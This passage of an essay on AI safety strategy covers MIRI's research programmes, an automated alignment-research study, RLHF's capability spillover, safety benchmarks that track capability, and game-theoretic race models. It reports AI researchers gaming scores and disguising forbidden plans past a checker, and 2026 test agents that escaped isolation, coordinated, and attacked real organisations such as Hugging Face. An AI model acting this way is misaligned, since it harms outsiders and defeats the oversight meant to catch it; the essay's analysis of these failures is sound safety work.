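The reviewers mostly found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive, with one paper a notable exception. Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers largely agreed that the programme was especially unlikely to help if, within 20 years, deep learning produced transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky had said something similar in 2012, but without specifying a technology or timeframe.

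The reviewers were not entirely independent of the old dispute, since they included Amodei and Steinhardt, who had shared Karnofsky's complaints about MIRI's strategy, and Karnofsky took part in the final discussion. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these subjects longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they wouldn't have time to discuss the work in enough depth. If that was right, the reviewers' reaction is weak evidence about the quality of the research.

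Open Philanthropy called its judgement of the programme's relevance tentative. It declined to recommend $1.5 million a year but recommended $500,000, partly because its judgement might be wrong and partly because MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right values at length as early as 2001. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* reports that Open Philanthropy raised its support to $3.75 million over three years. A donor can evidently doubt an organisation's approach and still value its contribution to the field.

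MIRI had meanwhile moved much of its effort to a different programme, which it began in 2017 and kept mostly private. Its researchers wanted new foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections used to train today's networks. They hoped to build AIs whose reasoning people could follow. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

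Part of Soares's reason was that he thought AGI might arrive before such slow work could pay off, so MIRI would do better to look for other plans. The waiting argument then counts against MIRI's own research, because nobody had yet invented the transparent AI it wanted. Waiting for that AI made sense only if it was likely to arrive in time.

MIRI kept some Agent Foundations research going for a few more years. By 2024 its main aim was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent extinction (MIRI, 2024). According to MIRI, the Agent Foundations team left that June to work independently. MIRI had considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as a separately funded group, but decided that parting made the most sense. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations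 team*, Jeremy Gillen announces that he and four others, including Scott Garrabrant from the old team, will continue the research at an organisation called Resolution. They still believe that nobody can safely build a superintelligence without a fundamentally better theory of minds.

Karnofsky was right, at least so far, to expect that MIRI's theory would have little effect. But Soares gave up on the 2017 programme because it was too slow. MIRI did not say that later tools had overtaken its theory, and its leaders remained pessimistic about most of the methods other researchers preferred. The episode also shows that an organisation can abandon a research programme without disaster. Nobody had launched a system, although MIRI spent about $7.4 million in 2020 and some of its staff had to find other work.

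### AI systems that do alignment research

Karnofsky's stronger prediction was that AI tools would take over the research itself. Chen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on this so far. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as an automated researcher and asked it to correct ten well-known failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy, in small open models. Kirchner works at Anthropic and Chen took part in its fellowship programme, so the study is partly Anthropic's test of its own model.

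For each failure, four copies of the AI first surveyed the literature. Five other copies then proposed methods, wrote them up, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and read one another's results. They could continue for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a more capable model, and the researchers threw out any method that clearly made the target worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

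Chen and colleagues scored a method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved on each test:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

If training raises a model's score on a test from 40% to 70%, it closes half of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test. With two tests and shares of 80% and 20%, the overall score is √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%, but it falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one test. An automated researcher therefore can't do well by fixing one test and neglecting another.

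For all ten failures, the top method improved the model on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, they paid 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours developing an idea. These ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

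People were at a disadvantage in this contest because they could not revise their ideas, whereas the AI's best result came from roughly 150 scored attempts. Taking the best of so many noisy scores also makes that result look better than it is. In a more interesting comparison, the AI started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose its own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so the human ideas made no measurable difference.

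In another trial, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was training it to do better on the same kind of simulated audit that produced the final score.

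The study also gives some support to the view that somebody has to start early. Nearly all the methods for sycophancy built on one earlier idea from the literature. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they tried each condition only once. Later tools did depend on earlier research, but mostly research on trained networks rather than the theory that SI had recommended. Donors in 2012 could not have funded much of that work, because the networks didn't exist yet.

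Chen and colleagues found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of those cases the AI resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by luck, but in some it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that checked its work. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they acknowledge that an AI more determined to win could tamper with the scoring or hide its behaviour better.

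The larger limitation is that all ten failures already had good tests. An AGI might fail in a way that nobody has thought to measure, or only after days of work on its own. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous AI is safe even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. The paper is concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about an AI more powerful than any tested so far.

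Combining the evidence is one of these tasks. Suppose three safety tests each have a 10% chance of falsely reassuring the developer. If they fail independently, all three will do so only 0.1% of the time, but if they share one flawed assumption, the chance could be as high as 10%. AIs with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and developers who reward them for convincing work will select for the mistakes that human reviewers miss.

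In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct theirs, because the mistake could lead them to release a dangerous AI. This is close to Karnofsky's own objection to Friendly AI, in which 100 experts approve an argument that nobody can test before the launch. Now the argument may come from AIs and be too complicated for the experts to follow. Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies. One is to train AIs on research that people can check and hope the skill carries over, and the other is to break a hard judgement into parts that people can check one at a time. They expect difficulties with both, because nobody can directly measure whether the skill has carried over, and people who have checked every part can still combine the parts wrongly.

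## Safety research and tests with harmful side effects

Bowkis and colleagues worry about safety research that reaches the wrong answer, but safety research can also raise the risk when it succeeds. Work meant to make AI safe can also make it more capable, which is called capability spillover. For example, if a new method makes a language model better at doing what people ask, more people will pay for the model, and its developer can spend the money on a more powerful one.

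Research with a large spillover can still lower the risk if its benefits are larger. The size of both depends on what would have happened anyway. If another team would have found the same method a month later, the research brought its benefits and spillover forward by only a month.

### How learning from human feedback works

The most debated example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy on its 2016 review of MIRI, began working on it at OpenAI in 2017. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explains that he considered this alignment research because he thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people evaluate what it does and train it to do what they rate highly. The alternative he had in mind was to write down human values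 as a formal utility function, which is close to what SI had hoped for.

Christiano didn't expect the simple version of training on human judgements to be enough for very powerful AI. People can misjudge the consequences of an action, and an AI might behave well until nobody can correct it. But most researchers he had spoken to before 2017 thought the method was too expensive to be practical, so they took little interest in these problems. He wanted a working version whose faults people could study. He considered starting with simulated judgements, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real ones would be more convincing.

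Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
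2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score.
3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model learns its scores by predicting which of two answers a person will prefer. If answer A has the score *r*ₐ and answer B the score *r*ᵦ, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

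1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' rankings as well as possible. The fit can't be perfect, because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

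Some of the improvement was clearly about safety. On tasks where an answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. But when told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3, and it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

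InstructGPT's improvement was therefore mostly in following instructions, which customers pay for. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that RLHF had helped users more than making the model 100 times larger would have. The final training of the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3. They considered this good news for alignment, since developers are more likely to adopt a method that needs little computing power. But the method was also a way to improve a product with very little computing power, which is what people worried about spillover had feared.

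### How much ChatGPT owed to RLHF

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. A critic commenting on Christiano's essay attributed most of this success to RLHF. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI.

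Christiano thought RLHF mattered much less. He thought ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He believed OpenAI could have achieved nearly the same effect by training the model to imitate good conversations. The critic doubted this, because collecting examples that taught a model to avoid everything controversial would have been much harder, and earlier chatbots had failed largely for that reason.

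OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers and had used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the successor was only modestly better. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI might also have initially trained the two models on different text, which would make even a large difference hard to interpret.

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing that became known as Sydney and behaved badly in public. The critic relied on a guess by Gwern that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and concluded that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product. Someone else replied that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney poorly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

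Neither case is a clean test, but they suggest that RLHF may have mattered more for preventing embarrassing answers than for improving good ones. If so, RLHF could have mattered a great deal to a company deciding whether to let the public use its chatbot, even if it made only a modest difference on ordinary questions.

### What would have happened without it

Christiano expected that others would discover RLHF and that companies would adopt it once it became valuable enough. He thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used it or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have avoided RLHF if other safety researchers had argued against it. The critic also claimed that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, was the only other company to have set up RLHF, but DeepMind had presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with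 it, in September 2022. The baseline therefore depends on whether you remove Christiano alone or everyone who worked on RLHF for safety reasons.

Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, its spillover made it harmful. Christiano correctly replied that doing something sooner makes a difference even if it was going to happen, and that a harmful effect still has to be weighed against the good ones.

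Their timing estimates were closer than the tone of the argument suggests. The critic guessed that total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion would have raised it by 2% to 5%. Christiano thought that might bring AGI forward by a week or two. He estimated the effect of the whole ChatGPT release at one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped things up by a few tenths of a per cent, or a few days over four years.

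Suppose, purely for illustration, that early work on RLHF let ten researchers start on harder alignment problems two years sooner, a gain of 20 person-years. If *N* safety researchers each lose a few weeks, *w*, because AGI arrives earlier, together they lose *Nw*/52 person-years.

| Weeks lost | Cost with 50 researchers | Cost with 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 person-year | 19 person-years |
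| 4 | 4 person-years | 77 person-years |
| 16 | 15 person-years | 308 person-years |

With 50 researchers, even the critic's highest estimate implies a loss smaller than the 20 person-years gained, but with 1,000, losing a single week nearly cancels the gain. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which weeks are lost. Christiano argued that if ChatGPT drew people's attention to AI a week early, the world mostly lost a week like those of 2018, when few people were doing anything about AI risk. That is right if the attention also brought safety researchers and regulators into the field sooner. If it attracted only investors, the lost time comes from the final years before AGI, when many more people will be working on safety and will have more dangerous systems to study.

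Christiano also thought that holding back RLHF would have postponed some of the danger without removing it. People would have underestimated what language models could do, and investment would have jumped later when they found out. He believed this would cancel most of the benefit of a slowdown. It probably cancels some, but there is little evidence on how much.

His case for the benefits is weaker. He had hoped to move on quickly to debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge, and to methods that break hard questions into easier ones. He had expected these to start working with fairly small models, but they needed models about 100 times larger. He therefore thought the most compelling argument against his work's impact was that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches suited to smaller models. He also granted that if human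 feedback can never align a powerful AI, most of the benefits he claimed aren't real.

Waiting was thus the safer way to gain the same knowledge, though it would have delayed the study of how RLHF fails by perhaps a few years. The early start was probably worth it on Christiano's estimate of a few days' acceleration, but probably not on the critic's estimate, unless most of the lost time came early. Christiano thought there was a better argument that safety-minded people did harm by helping to train large language models at all.

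### When a safety score measures capability

Researchers could avoid spillover more easily if they could tell safety progress from general progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks distinguish the two. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting a capability advance as a safety advance.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They combined these into one capability score per model using principal component analysis, a statistical method. This score captured about 71% of the variation between models. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant safer, then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means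 the reverse order.

| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of ethical norms (ETHICS) | 0.822 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.812 |
| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.787 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.314 |
| Not repeating a user's opinion back to them | −0.668 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

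Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Developers could raise their scores on those safety benchmarks by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research. But more capable models were more likely to flatter users and had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, so greater capability doesn't necessarily make a model safer.

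MT-Bench's high correlation with capability is directly relevant to RLHF, because the benchmark and the training method both reward a model for giving answers that people like. However, a correlation across models doesn't show that a particular method raises capability. A researcher could train one model to stop repeating misconceptions without making it better at mathematics. Ren and colleagues considered a rule that researchers compare methods only on the same model, but they had seen people ignore such rules once a benchmark became popular. They asked researchers to report each new benchmark's correlation with capability and to design benchmarks with a low correlation.

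They also concluded that the kind of alignment theory SI favoured was a counterproductive guide to research, because plausible arguments about what counts as safety failed to predict the correlations. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they set out arguments for and against each research area but didn't ask any theorists to predict the results.

In a later study, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether the record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Models' scores had a correlation of 0.71 with their general knowledge when the researchers averaged performance on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they counted just the safe records that the model judged safe. Whether R-Judge appears to measure capability therefore depends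 on how it is scored.

R-Judge's official score also ranks a program that answers "unsafe" every time above five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, even though those five distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. The program gets 0.690 because about 53% of the records are unsafe.

Wang and colleagues also found that small samples can give misleading results. Among 21 models, the more capable ones seemed more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding such behaviour. With 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16. Ren and colleagues used only 26 chat models, so some of their figures might also change in a larger sample.

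Weak models can also look safe because they fail to do anything useful. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents that operate phones on 700 risky moments, such as a page asking for payment. They recorded whether each agent took the safe action, took the unsafe one or did nothing useful. An agent called AutoGLM 9B avoided the unsafe action in 90.5% of the cases they scored, but it took the safe action in only 19%. In the other cases where it avoided the unsafe action, it tapped in the wrong place or otherwise failed to deal with the decision, and a more capable version might have acted unsafely.

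An agent's general ability strongly predicted whether it would do anything relevant (correlation 0.906), but barely predicted whether it chose safely when it did act (0.239). With only eight agents, the second figure is very uncertain, but the distinction between being able to act and acting safely is useful. A donor who funds whatever raises a safety score may be paying for capability, and a developer who trusts a weak model's good record may find that the next version is able to act and does so unsafely.

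### Nielsen's argument against alignment work

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues more broadly that much alignment work raises the risk of extinction even when it makes AI systems do what their developers want. He is writing about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at almost any intellectual task.

Nielsen begins from the claim that deep knowledge gives people the power to destroy as well as to build. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics but also helped lead to nuclear weapons. An ASI would speed up discovery and might find a cheap way to kill most of humanity, if one exists. It then wouldn't matter much whether the ASI obeyed people, because some people would use the discovery. An aligned ASI could refuse to help them, but other groups would build versions without such limits or remove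 the limits from existing ones. He cites researchers who spent a few hundred dollars to make an open model far more helpful to someone seeking to cause a pandemic.

Nielsen thinks alignment work makes this worse because it makes AI acceptable to customers, governments and the press. His main example is RLHF, which made ChatGPT polite enough to succeed. Companies will pay for this kind of safety because it sells, but they have much less reason to pay for defences against new weapons or for institutions able to govern ASI. He therefore advises people to work on those defences and institutions. He also says that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made extinction more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

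Nielsen accepts that alignment is useful. He compares it to arm strength for a swimmer, who needs it but will swim badly without training anything else. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the same institute, objected that if a single ASI ends up controlling the world, its alignment matters more than anything else. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only part of what makes ASI safe, and that companies would supply plenty of it. He thought alignment work had probably brought such an ASI closer while making it less likely that there would be only one, but admitted that the question was very complicated.

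The claim that companies will supply alignment anyway also weakens Nielsen's charge of harm. If a company can replace 90% of the work of any alignment researcher who leaves, a researcher who joins adds only a tenth of the benefit they seem to, and only a tenth of the spillover. Few alignment researchers can then have done much damage individually. Nielsen's argument works better as a case for spending their time on something else, since one more person working on governance might accomplish far more. That is a good reason to change jobs, but it doesn't show that their alignment work was making extinction more likely.

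The best defence of alignment research is that the market doesn't supply all of it. Customers can complain about a rude chatbot, but not about an AI that conceals what it knows or gives a wrong answer to a question nobody can check. Christiano recommended research on these failures, and he agreed that improving RLHF is not automatically good for safety. Nielsen's rule of avoiding work the market already wants allows this research, although he expects that following the rule will mostly lead people away from alignment.

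His argument is therefore strongest against alignment work that customers would have paid for anyway. It also depends on whether the extra time would be used well. Even a few weeks could be valuable if governments spent them building defences against new weapons, but if they did nothing, they would be just as unprepared when ASI arrived later.

### Tests that harmed outsiders

RLHF affected the risk indirectly, through products and investment. In 2026, some tests of AI systems directly damaged organisations that were not involved in the tests.

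Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026), OpenAI found four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and then moved to contain them.

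METR reported in "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI later tightened its internal controls and paused some training.

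OpenAI could have learned how well its agents hack without exposing a real company. It had meant to isolate them, so the safer alternative was the same test with working isolation and monitoring close enough to notice a failure. The test it ran was dangerous compared with that alternative. Not testing at all could have been worse, because OpenAI might then have released agents with the same abilities to the public without knowing how well they could hack.

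Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests". One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said the tests had been misconfigured. In "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026), the company wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

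Here too, a correctly configured test would have been safer and could have measured the same skills. The risk of an escape grows with the number of tests. If each test has a 1% chance of letting an agent reach the outside world, the chance of at least one escape in 100 tests is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A developer that runs thousands of tests needs a much lower failure rate, or a second barrier that still holds when someone misconfigures the first.

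A sealed test can show whether an agent will attack outsiders if the test simulates them. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests" (September 2026) that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks harmed nobody because the targets were simulated.

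Simulations can be misleading, because a model that recognises one may behave better or worse than it would outside. But a live test on people who haven't agreed to it is a poor way to find out how the model would behave. A tester who needs more realism can ask a company for permission to attack a copy of its systems while the company's staff watch.

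## How other developers respond to a safety plan

A sealed test harms nobody directly, but if its result makes a kind of AI look less dangerous, more companies may decide to use it. A new safety method may have the same effect. Economists call this risk compensation, which means that people take more risks because something has become safer.

Suppose a new method halves the chance that launching a powerful AI causes a catastrophe, from 10% to 5%. If only one developer launches, and would have launched anyway, the method halves the total risk. But if two more developers decide to launch because of the method, and the three risks are independent, the total risk rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, even though each launch is safer.

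### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

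A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with giving up safety. When *µ* is 2, giving up all safety helps a team as much as half the full range of capability.

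Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Beating an equally safe rival is worth *se*, so the expected benefit is *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs *ε*/*n*. The benefit and the cost are equal when

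*s* = *µ* / (*en*).

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses full safety.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses its safety level based on its lead over the second team, *Δ*. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety *Δ* below the leader's. The leader can set its safety as high as *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake. If the lead is 0.3 and *e* is 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%.

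The table applies their formulas with *µ* = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win a larger race. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

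In this model, a safety organisation can therefore raise the risk by starting its own team, as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did, or by publishing accurate measurements of each team's capabilities. But the model leaves out everyone outside the race. A government that reads the measurements might step in, and this could reduce the risk by more than publishing them increases it.

The result about information also depends on the details of the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that rivals who learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically cut safety. In this model, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when they are private, unless a small lead makes a large difference to who wins. The earlier model alone is therefore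 not a good enough reason to keep capabilities secret.

### When a safer technology gets more use

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose how much safety to give up, but nobody invents a safer technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines what happens when somebody does. In its model, two rival states develop a technology such as an AI weapon, and their knowledge of it grows over time. In each round, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the strongest version it can build. The strongest version gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster that hurts both sides. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk.

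In one of the paper's examples, both states are at the middle level of knowledge. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by 0.3, which represents the enmity between them. In each round, the weaker version has a 45% chance of winning, a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of doing nothing. The strongest version has only a 5% chance of doing nothing. If both states use the same version, the order is random, and the second state gets a turn only if nothing happens on the first. After each round, each state has a 25% chance of reaching the highest level of knowledge.

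If both use the weaker version, the chance of a disaster in one round is 5% + 50% × 5%, or 7.5%. The race continues at the same level if neither attempt does anything (25%) and neither state advances (56.25%). The total risk *D* is therefore

*D* = 0.075 + 0.25 × 0.5625 × *D*,

which gives 8.7%.

Suppose the strongest version has a 22% chance of causing a disaster. If its rival uses the weaker version, a state loses 0.224 on average by doing the same and 0.234 by using the strongest, so both states use the weaker one. Safety researchers then cut the risk of the strongest version to 16%. A state that uses it against a rival with the weaker version now loses only 0.174 on average, so both states switch to it. The total risk rises to 16.8%, and each state's average loss rises from 0.224 to 0.293, which leaves both worse off than if the researchers had failed.

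| Risk of the strongest version | Total risk if enmity is 0.3 | Total risk if enmity is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 8.7% (both use the weaker version) | 23.1% |
| 16% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| 8% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

In all the other cases, both states use the strongest version. At the lower level of enmity, researchers have to get its risk below about 8.3% before the world is safer than when they started. At the higher level, the states were already using the strongest version, so every reduction in its risk helps. The warning in *Safety Not Guaranteed* applies when rivals have been holding back from the riskiest technology and the research makes it just safe enough for them to start using it.

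Whether a state takes the risk also depends on how far behind its rival it is. A state that is far behind won't use a risky technology if it has little chance of winning with it. A state that is only somewhat behind may use it if losing would be very harmful, but it becomes more careful if it catches up. Higher enmity never lowers the risk in this model or in *Racing to the Precipice*, so building trust between rivals is a safer recommendation than helping either of them.

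Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they would make a large difference, or work on making a weaker version safer so that states prefer it. But researchers rarely know how much a government fears losing, which in the table determines whether the same discovery does good or harm. Waiting also has a downside if a rival is already using the dangerous version.

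### Careful companies and reckless ones

Companies can also respond to safety research by ignoring it. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this makes the research dangerous ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Without regulation, careful companies adopt new safeguards and slow down, while reckless companies do not. Investors then prefer the faster companies, whose better models also help them build the next ones, so a reckless company ends up in the lead.

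Suppose a careful company and a reckless one are equally likely to build the first AGI. In this invented example, the careful company's AGI would have a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, and the reckless company's would have a 30% risk. Researchers then develop a method that cuts the careful company's risk to 2%.

| What happens | Chance that the careful company is first | Risk from the reckless company | Total risk |
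|---|---|---|---|
| No new method | 50% | 30% | 17.5% |
| Only the careful company adopts it, and loses a lot of time | 40% | 30% | 18.8% |
| Only the careful company adopts it, and loses little time | 48% | 30% | 16.6% |
| The reckless company adopts the cheapest part | 40% | 27% | 17.0% |

The method does harm if it lowers the careful company's chance of being first by more than about five percentage points and the reckless company adopts none of it. Even a little adoption by the reckless company can reverse this, as the last row shows.

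The essay concedes that its premise about slowing down is perhaps its weakest. The human-feedback training behind InstructGPT was cheap and made the product more popular, so a company doesn't fall behind by adopting a method like that, although such methods bring the problem of capability spillover. The essay also grants that the leading companies' models are about equally capable despite their different attitudes to safety. Its best evidence that caution costs money is the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which, according to the essay, keeps federal contractors from using Anthropic's products.

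The argument is therefore plausible for expensive safeguards that companies adopt voluntarily, such as months of testing before a release, but much weaker for safety research in general. A law can't require a test that nobody has invented, so if researchers wait for the advocates, the advocates will have fewer measures to propose. A regulator may later need research that only careful companies use today.

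A commenter on *Richard Ngo's Shortform* thought that technical work and advocacy could both be counterproductive, and wanted people to evaluate the risks of each. For example, clumsy regulation could turn the AI industry or a political party against all later attempts to regulate AI.

### Critch's case for a model of society

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objects more broadly to treating technical work as safe in itself. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), he argues that the effect of a technical advance always depends on who receives it and what they do with it. His examples include obedience and interpretability, two standard goals of safety research. An obedient AI will help a user who asks it to write code for an unsafe AGI. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, helps developers understand what they are building, so they can build the next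 version faster.

Critch also objects to sorting research into "safety" and "capabilities" and assuming that safety work gives the world more time. When a method makes an AI do what companies want, they almost always use it to ship products sooner. He doesn't conclude that shipping sooner is always bad, because AGI might be more dangerous if it arrived later, when there would be far more computing power for it to take over. He advises researchers to work out how particular companies, governments and users will apply their results before calling those results safe.

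Some readers of the post thought this went too far. One argued that if an AI with badly specified goals is much more dangerous than an AI that obeys bad people, work on obedience is probably good even if nobody has studied how people will use it. Another thought that almost no human misuse could be as bad as an out-of-control superintelligence. But these replies also rely on a social model in which most of the people who control an obedient AI won't do anything catastrophic with it, and obedience won't lead companies to deploy AIs they would otherwise have kept in the laboratory.

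David Krueger, another AI researcher, calls the second problem the "ditch of danger" in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody has much reason to deploy an AI that rarely does what people want. Once it does many useful things, people have a huge incentive to deploy it, although they still can't trust it or explain how it works. Alignment research that gets an AI only this far could raise the risk, much as the partial improvement did in the race between two states.

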